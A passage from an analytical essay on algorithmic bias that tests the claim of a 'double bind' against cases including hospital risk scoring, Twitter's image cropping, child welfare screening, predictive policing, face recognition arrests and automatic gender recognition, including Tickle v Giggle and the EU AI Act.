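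The software did not use race. The gap arose because its developers trained it to predict patients' future medical costs as a stand-in for their future medical needs, since illness is hard to measure and insurers have a record of every bill. The software predicted costs about equally well for both groups. Black patients with the median score had later medical costs of $5,147, compared with $4,995 for white patients, so an auditor who checked only the cost predictions would have found little wrong.

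Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons for the lower spending, including poor access to transport, competing demands from work and children, distrust of doctors, and the way doctors treat Black patients. Accurate predictions of cost therefore made a Black patient look healthier than an equally ill white one.

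Hampton describes the study mostly correctly, but she adds that Black patients "pay more out of pocket on average". Obermeyer and colleagues give no out-of-pocket figures. They report total medical spending, which was higher on average for Black patients ($8,442 against $7,540) because they were sicker. Hampton's mistake obscures how the software went wrong, because the software would have moved Black patients up the list if they had cost more than equally ill white patients.

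In tests, changing what the software predicted fixed much of the problem. When the researchers trained a new version to predict costs, 14.1% of the highest-risk patients were Black. When they trained it on the same kind of data to predict active chronic conditions, 26.7% were. The manufacturer then repeated the analysis on its own records of 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. A new target that combined health and cost cut this excess by 84%, to 7,758. The researchers hoped to build the improvement into later versions, but the tests did not measure how many patients received more care.

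Doctors had not fixed the problem on their own. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with the 18.3% expected if the hospital had picked patients at random from each band of scores.

The case looks like an error in some ways. Predicting cost was standard across the industry, and the manufacturer confirmed the fault and worked with its critics, which is hard to reconcile with Hampton's claim that such harm is intentional. But predicting cost also suited the buyers, who wanted the extra care partly to save money. The new target could move sick Black patients up the list for a nurse, but it did nothing about the unequal treatment elsewhere in the health system that lay behind the $1,801 gap.

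The case does not show a bind, because patients whom the corrected software identifies as ill get more care, and nothing in the study suggests that they also get more surveillance.

### Twitter's cropped pictures

From 2018 Twitter used software to crop photographs in users' timelines. The software, trained on recordings of people's eye movements, estimated where viewers would look first and cropped the photograph around that point. In autumn 2020 users posted examples in which the preview showed a white person and cut out a Black one. Twitter replied in *Transparency around image cropping and changes to come* that it had tested the software for bias before launch but should have published its methods. Hampton wrote that the feature showed only light skin and had reduced a Black artist's income by hiding the Black subjects of the artist's work.

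Three Twitter employees then ran a larger test. Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra (2021), in *Image Cropping on Twitter*, put photographs of two celebrities side by side and recorded which one the software favoured, 10,000 times for each pairing of groups. Twitter's *Sharing learnings about our image cropping algorithm* (2021) summarised the results as differences from an even split, which work out as follows:

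| Pairing | How often the software favoured the first |
|---|---|
| White people over Black people | 54% |
| White women over Black women | 57% |
| White men over Black men | 52% |
| Women over men | 58% |

Hampton's "only" is too strong, since the software favoured the Black person in 46% of mixed pairs. But that average understates what could happen to one artist. The software always chose the highest-scoring point, however narrow the margin, so a person who scored slightly lower was cropped out of every preview of that picture. The test used photographs of celebrities, so it can't establish what happened to the artist.

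The cause is uncertain. The software's preference for white men over Black men reversed when Yee and colleagues scored each photograph separately before comparing them. They suspect that the software favoured contrast and that light skin stood out against the mostly dark backgrounds. In a user's informal test on plain white backgrounds, it favoured Black faces. Yee and colleagues do not accept contrast as an excuse. They cite Ruha Benjamin's history of colour photography, in which Kodak set its film standards using pictures of white women, so darker skin came out badly. Benjamin uses the term "coded exposure" for being both under- and overexposed to technology, an idea close to Hampton's double bind.

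Twitter's engineers could have adjusted the software until it favoured each group half the time. The researchers argued that this would not end the harm, because the meaning of a crop depends on the picture. Cropping a Black person out of a photograph of software engineers is different from doing so in a photograph of criminals, and the software can't distinguish the two cases. It could reach an even split by cropping Black people out of photographs of engineers and keeping them in photographs of criminals.

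In May 2021, after a trial that started in March, Twitter began showing all users standard-shaped photographs uncropped and let them preview their own pictures before posting. The company concluded that "how to crop an image is a decision best made by people". Removing the software ended both harms for these pictures, since it could no longer hide a person or pick one out. Twitter could do this easily because its business did not depend on cropping. Institutions that depend on their software, as many welfare agencies and police forces do, would find this harder.

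### Screening poor families

For her welfare example, Hampton cites *Automating Inequality* (2018) by the political scientist Virginia Eubanks. One of Eubanks's cases is a tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh. According to the county's *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, child welfare staff have used it since August 2016 to help decide how to respond to reports of suspected abuse or neglect. According to *The Devil is in the Details*, from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), staff must investigate allegations of abuse or severe neglect regardless of the tool, and for other reports it estimates how likely a child is to end up in foster care.

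Eubanks objected that the tool learned from public records. A mother who gets addiction treatment from a county clinic leaves a record that may raise her score, while one who pays a private doctor leaves no such record. The Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG), a nonprofit that audited the tool with the ACLU, also objected to how long such records last. HRDAG (2023) quotes the audit team's conclusion that some predictors were "casting permanent suspicion" on families, who had no way to clear themselves.

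A comparison of decisions before and after the tool arrived gives a more mixed picture. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*, looked at reports that staff could choose whether to investigate. They also calculated what would have happened if the agency had investigated every child whom the tool rated as high-risk:

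| | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| Staff using the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| Tool alone (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |

Following the tool alone would have more than doubled the racial gap, which supports Eubanks. But staff did not follow it that closely, and the gap hardly changed. These figures replaced an earlier set after the county supplied better data. The finding on race held in both analyses, but the tool was more accurate than staff overall in the first and slightly less accurate in the second. Accuracy is also hard to judge here because an investigation can itself lead to a child's removal.

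Black children made up 48% of the children in these hotline reports, in a county where about 13% of residents are Black. Much of their hypervisibility therefore came from callers, before any software produced a score.

Caseworkers elsewhere may ignore such scores too. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Wildeman, 2026) uses verbatim transcripts of caseworkers' discussions. The caseworkers paid attention only to very high or very low scores. They did not resist the software on principle, but they seldom changed their decisions to match a score they disagreed with. In those cases, they said that the software relied too much on the past and lacked context.

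The best evidence against Hampton comes from a randomised trial of a similar tool in Colorado. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, let teams of child protection workers see a score from 1 to 20 for a random selection of reported families. The trial covered 4,681 cases. The score came from child welfare records that the workers could already look up, so the agency didn't have to collect new data. Hospital admissions for injuries were 21% lower among children whose teams could see the score, although teams investigated the same share of families overall with and without it.

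The tool also seems to have reduced unnecessary surveillance of Black families. Without it, workers investigated Black children at much higher rates than other children, even after the researchers allowed for differences in risk. With it, they investigated low-scoring Black children about as often as other low-scoring children, and the researchers could not detect any resulting increase in harm. If this result holds up, the tool had the opposite effect from the one Hampton would expect.

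The result calls for caution because only 4% of the children in the sample were Black. The tool's developer also helped lead the research programme that included the trial, although the researchers registered their plans in advance and measured harm with hospital records that the agency did not control. They also found that workers provided some of the protection, estimating that following the score alone would have put Hispanic and low-income children under more surveillance than workers using the tool did.

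A fairer score does not always lead to a fairer service. *Algorithm-Assisted Decision Making and Racial Disparities in Housing* (2024) examined a different Allegheny County tool, which helps decide which homeless people get housing. The county had replaced a widely used questionnaire that researchers had criticised as racially biased. The new scores were distributed similarly across racial groups, and staff followed them more closely than they had followed the old ones. Yet there was no evidence that racial gaps in who received services fell by a similar amount. The researchers attributed this to a back-up questionnaire that staff used for people with poor records, and to eligibility conditions such as being a veteran or chronically homeless. The result fits Frye's birdcage, since the county had changed one barrier while others kept the gap in place.

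### Predictive policing and its feedback loop

Predictive policing software uses police records, which contain only the crimes that police learned about, and those depend partly on where police were looking. Obermeyer and colleagues mention policing as another example of the fault they found in health care, because the software predicts recorded crime instead of actual crime.

Suppose that neighbourhoods A and B have the same amount of drug dealing. Police patrolled A more heavily last year, so their records show 60 offences in A and 40 in B. They now have ten patrols, and each patrol finds five offences a month wherever it goes. One department divides its patrols in proportion to the records. It sends six to A, which find 30 offences, and four to B, which find 20. Another department sends all ten patrols to whichever neighbourhood has more recorded crime. The records then develop like this:

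| | Patrols in proportion: total in A and B | A's share | All patrols to the top area: total in A and B | A's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60 and 40 | 60% | 60 and 40 | 60% |
| Month 1 | 90 and 60 | 60% | 110 and 40 | 73% |
| Month 2 | 120 and 80 | 60% | 160 and 40 | 80% |
| Month 3 | 150 and 100 | 60% | 210 and 40 | 84% |

The department that divides its patrols never learns that the neighbourhoods are alike. The other department gets worse each month, and its chief could cite the growing total in A as proof that the software chose the right place.

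The first department can easily correct its figures by dividing the offences found by the number of patrols. This gives 30 ÷ 6 = 5 for A and 20 ÷ 4 = 5 for B, so the neighbourhoods are alike. The department that sends everyone to A can't make this correction, because it has no new information about B. In 2018 the computer scientist Danielle Ensign and colleagues proved that such loops occur in a mathematical model of predictive policing and showed how to prevent them by changing the data that the software receives.

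Kristian Lum and William Isaac published the best-known test on real data in 2016, while working with the Human Rights Data Analysis Group. They applied the published algorithm behind PredPol, a commercial product, to drug crime records from Oakland, California. A national health survey suggested that people used drugs fairly evenly across the city, but police had recorded drug crime mostly in poorer, largely non-white neighbourhoods. The software would have sent officers back to those neighbourhoods, exposing Black residents to targeted policing at about twice the rate of white residents.

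Lum and Isaac ran a simulation, and no Oakland officer followed its forecasts. PredPol also said it did not forecast drug crime and relied on crimes that victims report. Victims' reports depend less on patrols, so using them weakens the feedback loop. It doesn't remove the problem entirely, since people in some neighbourhoods call the police less often than people in others.

A field experiment in Los Angeles, also published in 2018, found no sign that the software made racial disparities worse. Officers followed the software's forecasts on some days and human analysts' forecasts on others. The racial make-up of arrests did not differ significantly between the two. Two of the three researchers had helped to found PredPol. The analysts, like the software, worked from police records, so the result suggests only that the software was no more discriminatory than the usual way of choosing places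 to patrol. It does not show that the usual way was fair.

Later reporting weakened the case for using the software at all. In 2021 The Markup and Gizmodo analysed more than five million PredPol forecasts and found that they were concentrated in neighbourhoods with more Black, Latino and poor residents. Two years later The Markup compared forecasts for Plainfield, New Jersey, with reported crimes and found that fewer than one in 200 forecasts matched.

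Engineers can stop the loop, but they can't decide whether a neighbourhood needs more patrols. If neighbourhoods A and B in the example each received five patrols, their residents would face equal chances of arrest for drugs. Hampton would still object, because she thinks the police should not target either neighbourhood. She does not discuss the opposite harm, in which police ignore a neighbourhood when its residents need help.

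### Wrongful arrests and the accuracy of face recognition

The two harms occur together most clearly when police use face recognition. Software that confuses one Black person with another fails to recognise both, and that error can send an innocent person to jail.

In February 2023 Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff, a Black woman who was eight months pregnant, for robbery and carjacking. Officers had run a face from a petrol station's video through face recognition software, which returned an old police photograph of her. The victim then picked her photograph from a set that officers showed him. Police held her for about 11 hours, and prosecutors dropped the case a month later. She was the sixth person in the United States, all of them Black, to say publicly that a false match had led to a wrongful accusation.

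By June 2026, the number had grown to over a dozen wrongful arrests in recent years, according to CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition*. This is a minimum, because an arrest is counted only if the person learns that police used the software and makes it public. Nobody knows how many searches police run, so the rate of wrongful arrests per search can't be calculated. The first six people counted were all Black, which is strong evidence of a racial pattern but doesn't by itself establish the cause. Possible causes include higher error rates for Black faces, the large share of Black people in collections of police photographs, and heavier use of the software in cities with many Black residents.

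A single false match can do lasting damage. Jalil Richardson of Charlotte, North Carolina, says he lost his job, his home and custody of two children because of one, according to Oladeji (2026), in *North Carolina man says AI misidentification led to wrongful arrest*. Payne (2026), in *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom*, reports on a 38-year-old man whose arrest cost him $45,000 and led to a court order separating him from his daughter. A judge ordered officials to erase his record, but a police report remained, like the old names that Keyes describes.

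Many researchers and companies want to make face recognition work equally well on every face. In Real Life, Keyes reports the writer Zoé Samudzi's objection that police use the software to control people, so improving it on Black faces strengthens a dragnet aimed at people police already harass. Keyes concludes that reform only makes "violent systems more efficiently violent". Hampton agrees, and says that as a Black person she does not want a police surveillance tool to recognise her face.

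Their argument applies to false negatives, when the software misses someone police are looking for. If police are searching for protesters or undocumented migrants, each miss may protect somebody. But inaccurate software does not protect an innocent person whose photograph is in the collection. If it is bad at telling Black women apart, it will show detectives more innocent Black women as possible matches.

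This gives a good reason to reduce false matches, and engineers can do so without reducing misses. If they require a closer resemblance before the software reports a match, it will wrongly match fewer innocent people and miss more wanted ones. Someone who shares Samudzi's fear of the dragnet could support this change. It doesn't help, though, if police use the software to list the nearest faces however poor the resemblance, because they will get a list even when the wanted person is not in the collection and everyone on it is innocent.

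Greater accuracy may also prevent fewer false matches than expected if police respond by searching more photographs. The expected number of false matches in a search is the number of photographs multiplied by the chance of a false match for each one. With 10 million photographs and a chance of one in a million, police can expect 10 false matches. If engineers cut that chance to one in 10 million, police can expect one, but if they then search 100 million photographs, they are back to 10. The dragnet argument depends on the prediction that better software will encourage wider use. This is plausible, but Keyes offers no figures to support it.

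Better software could also mislead witnesses more easily. It finds faces that closely resemble the one in the video, so a person it wrongly suggests may look very much like the culprit. A witness who then chooses that person's photograph seems to confirm the match, but is partly repeating the software's mistake. Police therefore need other kinds of evidence, such as where the person was at the time.

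A court has now given officers a reason to look for such evidence. In Florence, Kentucky, police arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio in 2024 for cheque fraud after a face recognition match, and prosecutors dropped the charges when he showed he had not been at the bank. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that a federal judge ruled in November that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". The judge also refused at this stage to give the detective the immunity that often protects police from lawsuits.

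The ruling addresses the weakness that the software's designers can't fix. According to Osorio's complaint, his local police department already had a policy of treating a match as only a lead, but the detective did not follow it properly. The possibility of personal liability may change officers' behaviour more than a policy or a lower error rate. Even so, a corroboration rule protects only innocent people, not those whom police correctly identify but should never have been looking for. Samudzi's objection still applies in their cases, and only limits on using the software, such as the bans some cities have adopted, would help them.

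### What would count against the double bind

Technical correction worked best where being identified by the software brings people something they want. Patients want a nurse, so software that recognises more illness helps them. If a high score had led to an investigation, the same correction would have made matters worse. Better data can stop the police from sending patrols to the wrong place, and more accurate face recognition can keep some innocent people out of jail, but neither can make people welcome a patrol or a search. Whether a fault is "just" an error therefore depends less on the software than on what the institution does with the people the software identifies.

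Hampton's claim that there is "always" a violent outcome is too strong. Nothing in the hospital study suggests that better recognition led to punishment, and Twitter ended its problem by removing the software. Hampton also writes that oppression changes its form to suit its purpose, so she could reply that an improvement in one place only means the harm will return in another. But if every improvement counts as a change of form, no evidence could count against the double bind, and we could learn nothing from it about particular systems.

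A narrower version of the double bind could be tested, predicting that when an institution corrects one of the two harms for a group, the group suffers more of the other. Researchers could follow the Black patients whom the corrected hospital software adds to the list, and check whether their health improves and whether insurers use the extra records against them. They could also count police searches and wrongful arrests before and after a face recognition upgrade. If wrongful arrests fell and searches did not rise, the double bind would be wrong about that system. If searches rose so much that police arrested as many innocent Black people as before, Samudzi and Keyes would be right.

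The Colorado trial comes close to such a test, and its result counts against Hampton's argument. Workers investigated fewer low-risk Black children without any detectable increase in harm to them. A larger trial in a county with more Black families would provide much stronger evidence either way.

Those studies would also need to report on Black women and girls separately. The double bind is meant to describe people who face several kinds of oppression at once, but the main results on hospital software and child welfare screening compare all Black people with all white people. Twitter's test did give separate figures, as *Gender Shades* had, and the racial gap it found was more than three times as large for women as for men.

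## Whether machines can assign gender without harm

Twitter's test compared women with men, so someone had to decide who counted as a woman, as Buolamwini and Gebru had for *Gender Shades*. Commercial software assigns gender from the face alone, and Os Keyes argues that it can't do so without harming trans people, however accurate it becomes. This argument requires both evidence that the software mislabels trans people more often than others and a reason to think that even a correct label would wrong them.

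### How the software chooses

Developers of automatic gender recognition train a classifier on photographs that people have labelled "male" or "female", usually by looking at the faces and guessing. The program finds the face in each picture and converts it into numbers that describe features such as its shape or skin texture. Given a new photograph, it calculates a score for each label and returns the one with the higher score. The two scores add up to about one, so when one falls, the other rises.

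*How Computers See Gender* (Scheuerman, Paul and Brubaker, 2019) gives an extreme example of this forced choice. Software from the company Clarifai scored a photograph of a young woman beside a statue as 0.500002 feminine and 0.49997 masculine, and so labelled her feminine. Microsoft's service returned only the label, so a customer could not have known how close such a decision was. A score near 0.5 means that the program rates the two labels as about equally likely, not that the person is non-binary. The program may label a non-binary person "female" with near certainty.

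Engineers have proposed several uses for automatic gender labels. A billboard could show cars to men and dresses to women. A camera at a bathroom door could alert an operator when someone of the "wrong" gender walks in. A trans man who is shown dresses by the billboard is insulted, but a trans woman flagged by the camera may be confronted by a guard or the police.

### What the engineers assumed

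In *The Misgendering Machines*, Keyes (2018) read 58 papers published between 1995 and 2017 in seven highly cited computer vision journals and conferences to learn how the field understood gender. Keyes checked whether the papers assumed that gender is binary, that it is immutable, and that it is physiological, meaning that a person's body reveals it.

| Papers | Binary | Immutable | Physiological |
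|---|---|---|---|
| Focused on gender | 92.9% | 71.4% | 82.1% |
| Used gender only to test a general method | 96.7% | 73.3% | 40.0% |
| All 58 | 94.8% | 72.4% | 60.3% |

In one paper, researchers wrote that they suspected a face their program had tagged as female was "a man in a wig", without considering that the person might be a trans woman. Most of the papers outside Keyes's count offered no broader view of gender. They either didn't discuss the subject or relied on other outward signs, such as lipstick.

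Keyes also examined 12 papers in human-computer interaction, the study of how people use technology, that used gender recognition as a research tool. None mentioned trans people or noted any limit in how the tool defined gender. One team compared the software's labels with words in Twitter users' own profiles, such as "mother" or "dad". The labels matched the profiles of 82% of 2,433 women and 86% of 2,033 men. Later researchers cited this kind of check as evidence that the method was reliable, although the labels contradicted the profiles of about one user in six.

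The analysis has limits. Keyes coded the papers alone, so nobody checked whether a second reader would have classified them the same way. A dataset with only two labels counted as binary even if its makers knew they were simplifying. The sample left out smaller specialist journals, though Keyes thought the pattern was too consistent for them to change it. Keyes, who is trans and white, also warned against treating the paper as "the trans view".

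Thieme, Saunders and Ferreira (2024), in *From language to algorithm*, later read 50 papers from 2010 to 2020, with two people coding each one. Only seven considered trans or non-binary people, and those mostly described transition as a medical process with a fixed end. Because the search terms included "trans" and "non-binary", the sample should have contained more such papers than a random one would, so the real share was probably below 14%. The result supports Keyes on what the engineers thought, but researchers had to test the software and ask people about it to learn what it did to them.

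### Interviews and a test of commercial services

Hamidi, Scheuerman and Branham (2018), in *Gender Recognition or Gender Reductionism?*, interviewed 13 trans people, three of whom worked in technology. Seven thought being misgendered (treated as the wrong gender) by a machine would feel worse than being misgendered by a person, three thought it would feel the same, and three thought it would feel better.

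Some participants who expected being misgendered by a machine to be worse than being misgendered by a person pointed out that you can correct a person. Others thought a computer's label would hurt more because it would seem more objective. Ruha Benjamin has written about this trust in machines. One participant who expected it to be better said she would just think the machine was stupid. None of the 13 could name a benefit for the people the software labels, although one hoped that a well-made system might be "empowering".

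The interviewees were responding to imagined situations, and 13 people can't show how common any view is among trans people. The interviews are better evidence of what the harms might be. Accuracy wasn't the only worry, since several interviewees objected that the software would label them without their consent.

Scheuerman and colleagues measured the errors. They collected 2,450 public Instagram photographs, 350 for each of seven hashtags that people had put on pictures of themselves, and ran them through four commercial services. The hashtag counted as the right answer. Correct labels were as follows:

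| Hashtag | Amazon | Clarifai | IBM | Microsoft | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman | 99.4% | 95.1% | 98.6% | 100.0% | 98.3% |
| Man | 95.4% | 98.3% | 97.4% | 99.4% | 97.6% |
| Trans woman | 90.6% | 77.4% | 94.3% | 87.1% | 87.3% |
| Trans man | 61.7% | 76.0% | 71.4% | 72.8% | 70.5% |

On average, the services mislabelled trans men about 12 times as often as people who used the hashtag for men, and trans women about seven times as often as people who used the hashtag for women. Scheuerman and colleagues scored the services at 0% accuracy on the 1,050 photographs tagged "nonbinary", "genderqueer" or "agender", because neither available label could be right.

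CU Boulder's announcement, *Facial recognition software has a gender problem* (2019), put the error rate for transgender people at more than one third, which overstates the average for trans men and trans women. Of the rates for these two groups, only Amazon's for trans men, 38.3%, was above a third.

The photographs were clear pictures of single faces that people had chosen to post, so classifiers would probably do worse on images from a shop camera. The groups may also overlap, because some people who used the hashtag for women may be trans. The table doesn't divide the results by race, although Keyes had asked for an audit that covered race and trans identity together. An average for trans women could hide a much higher error rate for Black trans women, as the averages in *Gender Shades* hid the rate for darker-skinned women.

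Some critics deny that these are errors. The College Fix's *Researchers find facial recognition software recognizes sex, not gender identity* presents the study as evidence that the software detects a person's sex. But a program that detected sex assigned at birth would have labelled nearly all the trans women male, whereas these services labelled 87.3% of them female. The software responds to appearance, which hormones, hair and make-up can change, so it is an unreliable test of sex as well as of gender.

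Newer tests cover other groups but don't replace the 2019 figures. *Facial Analysis Systems and Down Syndrome* (2025) tested Amazon's and Clarifai's services on people with and without Down syndrome. Both services labelled gender correctly in 85% of the photographs of men and boys with the condition, compared with 94% (Amazon) and 97% (Clarifai) for those without it. All the mislabelled males with Down syndrome were children or teenagers, so age may explain part of the gap. *Fairness through Feedback* (2025) still relied on the 2019 results to describe how gender-labelling software treats trans people, although two of the four services in the 2019 test no longer sell gender labelling.

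### Airport scanners and the two buttons

Software can also cause trouble when a human assigns the gender. Sasha Costanza-Chock, a non-binary, trans design scholar, described an example in a 2018 essay and in the book *Design Justice* (2020). At Detroit's airport in 2017, Costanza-Chock had to stand in a scanner that uses radio waves to find objects under clothing. An officer looked at each passenger and pressed a pink button for female or a blue one for male. The scanner then compared the passenger's body with the template for that gender and highlighted on a screen any area that differed too much.

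The scanner highlighted Costanza-Chock's groin if the officer pressed "female" and the chest if the officer pressed "male", so either way an officer had to search Costanza-Chock by hand. This is a much clearer double bind than most of Hampton's cases, because one machine produces both harms and the passenger can't avoid them by looking more masculine or more feminine.

Costanza-Chock used Collins's matrix of domination to explain why the same alarm affects people differently. A white professor with an American passport and a job at a famous university could expect to undergo a humiliating search and then fly home. A trans passenger who was also an immigrant, Muslim or Black might have more to fear. The scanners also stopped many Black women because of their hair, so a template that fits most passengers can fail people for reasons other than gender.

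The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs American airport security, announced in March 2022 that it would install software that doesn't need a gender, and it began replacing the old version the following year. Officers using the new software no longer have to choose between two gender buttons when both are wrong for the passenger, but the software doesn't determine who searches a passenger after an alarm. In February 2025, after President Trump's order on gender, the TSA barred its trans officers from searching passengers by hand and decided to match officers to passengers by "biological sex" for searches. A trans woman may now set off fewer alarms, but if she sets one off, a man is supposed to search her under this rule.

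### Which fixes meet which objections

Keyes has three main objections to gender recognition. The software makes more mistakes about trans people, it has no correct answer for non-binary people, and it takes a decision about gender away from the person concerned. The proposed fixes meet different ones:

| Fix | Fewer mistakes about trans men and women | A correct answer for non-binary people | People decide for themselves |
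|---|---|---|---|
| More trans faces in the training data | Probably | No | No |
| More categories | No | Sometimes | No |
| Letting people correct the label | Yes | If the options include their gender | Partly |
| Asking people | Yes | If the options include their gender | Yes, if they may decline |
| No gender output | No labels to get wrong | No labels to get wrong | Yes |

Training gender classifiers on more trans faces would probably reduce their mistakes, just as Microsoft reduced its errors on darker-skinned women after *Gender Shades*. But collecting those faces can put trans people in danger. *Gender Recognition Technology* (Scheuerman and Brubaker, 2021) describes a dataset of trans people's faces taken from YouTube, built to recognise the same person before and after transition. Hamidi and colleagues note that the collectors did not ask the people in the videos for permission.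 Such a dataset could help a hostile government find trans people.

If software had a third label for non-binary people, most of the people it gave that label to could be wrongly labelled, because non-binary people are a small share of the population. If 1% of people are non-binary, and a program recognises 90% of them but also gives the label to 5% of everyone else, then among 10,000 people it correctly labels 90 non-binary people and wrongly labels 495 others. About 85% of those it calls non-binary aren't. Real software would probably do worse, because non-binary people have no particular look. Keyes also asks how anyone could include every non-binary gender.

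Letting people correct their gender label, as *Fairness through Feedback* recommends, respects their knowledge of themselves. This works when someone sets up an account, but not when a billboard's software labels someone walking past, because that person may never learn of the label.

Keyes prefers asking people their gender, and advises researchers to use the gender people state. Asking meets all three objections if the question is optional and allows more than two answers. But companies mainly want the software to classify strangers in a crowd, and asking can't do that. People who want to restrict a space by sex assigned at birth also reject asking, because anyone can give any answer. Face software doesn't solve their problem either, as the 87.3% figure shows.

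Keyes's simplest recommendation is not to build gender recognition. Designers should ask whether they need gender at all, and if they do, whether it stands in for something they could measure directly. For example, a cosmetics company wants to find people who wear make-up, some of whom are men. The European Union's highest court reasoned similarly in January 2025, when it ruled that a French rail company did not need to make customers choose "Monsieur" or "Madame" to buy a ticket.

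Keyes's central argument is that gender rests on self-knowledge, so a trans-inclusive system that assigns it without consent is "a contradiction in terms". This is convincing for systems that act on individuals, such as the bathroom camera, but weaker for systems that only count people. In 2016 the Geena Davis Institute, which studies women's representation in the media, used automatic gender recognition to measure screen time in popular films and found that men appeared for almost twice as long as women. The software probably mislabelled some actors, and it could not count non-binary ones. But nobody lost access to anything because of a label, and the result gave campaigners evidence of sexism. Keyes could reply that such a study still encourages readers to believe that there are two genders and that a face reveals them. That is a harm, though a smaller one than being stopped by a guard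 at a bathroom door.

Developers can also remove gender from a product and still use it in tests. An auditor can ask volunteers for their gender and then check whether a face-matching program fails more often for trans women, even if the program never guesses anyone's gender.

### Companies that withdrew the labels

Google and Microsoft have both chosen to remove gender labels. Google's image service described pictures with words such as "man" and "woman", though it never had a separate gender classifier. Scheuerman and colleagues found that the service tagged a trans man with long wavy hair and red lipstick as a "lady". In February 2020 Google told customers that the service would use "person" instead, because appearance doesn't reveal gender.

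Microsoft announced in June 2022 that it would stop offering software that infers gender, age and emotional state from faces. New customers lost access at once and existing ones a year later, but Microsoft kept some of these functions in tools for people with disabilities, such as an app that describes surroundings to blind users. The company had already fixed most of the inaccuracy that *Gender Shades* exposed, so its withdrawal supports Keyes's view that accuracy was not the only problem.

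Other companies kept the feature, and Amazon's and Clarifai's services still returned gender labels in the Down syndrome test. Amazon tells customers in its documentation that the label describes how a face looks, not the person's gender identity, but they can ignore that advice. Chatbots that accept pictures can also describe the people in them as men or women, so a developer who loses one labelling service can easily find a substitute.

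### Tickle v Giggle

An Australian lawsuit concerned an app that used faces to decide who is a woman. Sall Grover founded the app, Giggle for Girls, as a safe social network for women only. Applicants uploaded a selfie, and face recognition software purported to assess whether they were cis women or looked like cis women, according to the Victorian Government Solicitor's Office's *Full Federal Court hands down landmark decision on gender identity discrimination*. The law firm Sprintlaw notes that somebody had deliberately set the software below its maximum reliability.

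Roxanne Tickle, a trans woman whose birth certificate records her as female, applied in early 2021, and the software let her in. In September or early October a human reviewer looked at her selfie and removed her. She asked to return but was not readmitted, so she sued under the Sex Discrimination Act, which has covered gender identity since 2013.

In the Federal Court of Australia's *Tickle v Giggle for Girls Pty Ltd (No 2)* (2024), Justice Bromwich found that requiring users to look like cis women was indirect discrimination, which means setting a condition that puts one group at a disadvantage. He rejected the claim of direct discrimination because Tickle had not proved that Grover knew she was trans. He found that Grover had removed her because Grover thought she looked like a man. He awarded Tickle 10,000 Australian dollars.

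Both sides appealed. In May 2026, three judges of the Federal Court of Australia ruled in *Giggle for Girls Pty Ltd v Tickle* that Grover and her company had directly discriminated against Tickle twice, by removing her and by refusing to readmit her. The Act's definition of gender identity includes appearance, and the judges held that a company can discriminate directly without knowing that the person is trans. They doubled the award to 20,000 dollars, 8,000 of it for aggravating conduct.

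Grover believes that only sex at birth makes someone a woman, and her lawyers defended the app as a special measure to promote equality between women and men. The judges held that such a measure is not a defence against a claim of gender identity discrimination. They noted that Grover's side had not relied on the Act's general exemptions, one of which covers services that can be provided only to one sex, so the ruling does not end all single-sex services. Watson (2026), in *High Court rejects Sall Grover appeal in long-running gender case*, reports that in September Australia's highest court refused to hear a further appeal because it saw no reason to doubt the judges' reading of the special-measures rule.

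The software gave Tickle the result she wanted, and a person then overruled it, which counts against any simple claim that only machines misgender. But both the software and the reviewer were deciding from a photograph whether a stranger was a woman, which is what Keyes objects to. The law firm Sparke Helmore's *Not a giggling matter* treats the case as a warning about the "human in the loop", the person who checks a machine's decisions. Reviewers can only correct a machine's mistakes if their own standard is better.

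The ruling probably also matters for apps that rely on software alone. If a company can discriminate without knowing that someone is trans, it will struggle to defend itself by arguing that its software didn't identify that person as trans.

### What European law forbids

Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned systems that sort individuals by biometric data, such as measurements of the face, to infer their race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation. The ban doesn't mention gender, so it doesn't stop software from inferring a person's gender from their face.

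Legislators knew about the gap. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted for a broader ban on biometric sorting by protected characteristics, including gender and gender identity. The narrower list came out of later negotiations with the member states' governments. Even the narrower ban has exceptions, including one for some uses by the police.

Gender recognition might still count as "high-risk", the Act's category for systems that companies may sell only if they meet certain requirements. The category includes biometric sorting by "sensitive or protected attributes". An explanatory passage in the Act refers to EU privacy law's list of sensitive data, which leaves out sex and gender. But EU equality law prohibits sex discrimination, and EU courts have applied that protection to people who have undergone gender reassignment. Lawyers can therefore argue either side until a court decides.

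The answer will make little difference until 2 December 2027, when companies that make high-risk systems of this kind will have to start checking their training data, keeping records and arranging for human oversight. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July postponed them. The training-data rules could push developers to test their software on trans people. The oversight rule would not have helped Tickle, because a human overseer removed her.

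One of the Act's duties has applied since August 2026. Anyone who uses a biometric sorting system must tell the people exposed to it, except in certain police uses. A shop whose billboard guesses gender would have to tell its customers. Hamidi and colleagues had recommended that designers inform people and let them opt out, but this rule requires only that people be informed.

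## What equal results for every group leave out

Keyes would object to a billboard that guesses customers' gender even if the shop told them about it and the software made equally few mistakes about every group, because a machine would still be deciding people's gender. Other critics make a similar objection to fairness measures in general. Some argue that comparing rates for combined groups, such as Black women, captures little of what Crenshaw and Collins meant by intersectionality. Others argue that a system can treat every group equally and still harm all of them.

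### Kong's case against parity

Most computer scientists who write about intersectional fairness define it as parity, meaning roughly equal rates for all combined groups, as in the formulas of Kearns and of Foulds. The philosopher Kong (2022) argues in *Are "Intersectionally Fair" AI Algorithms Really Fair to Women of Color?* that this definition misunderstands both intersectionality and fairness.

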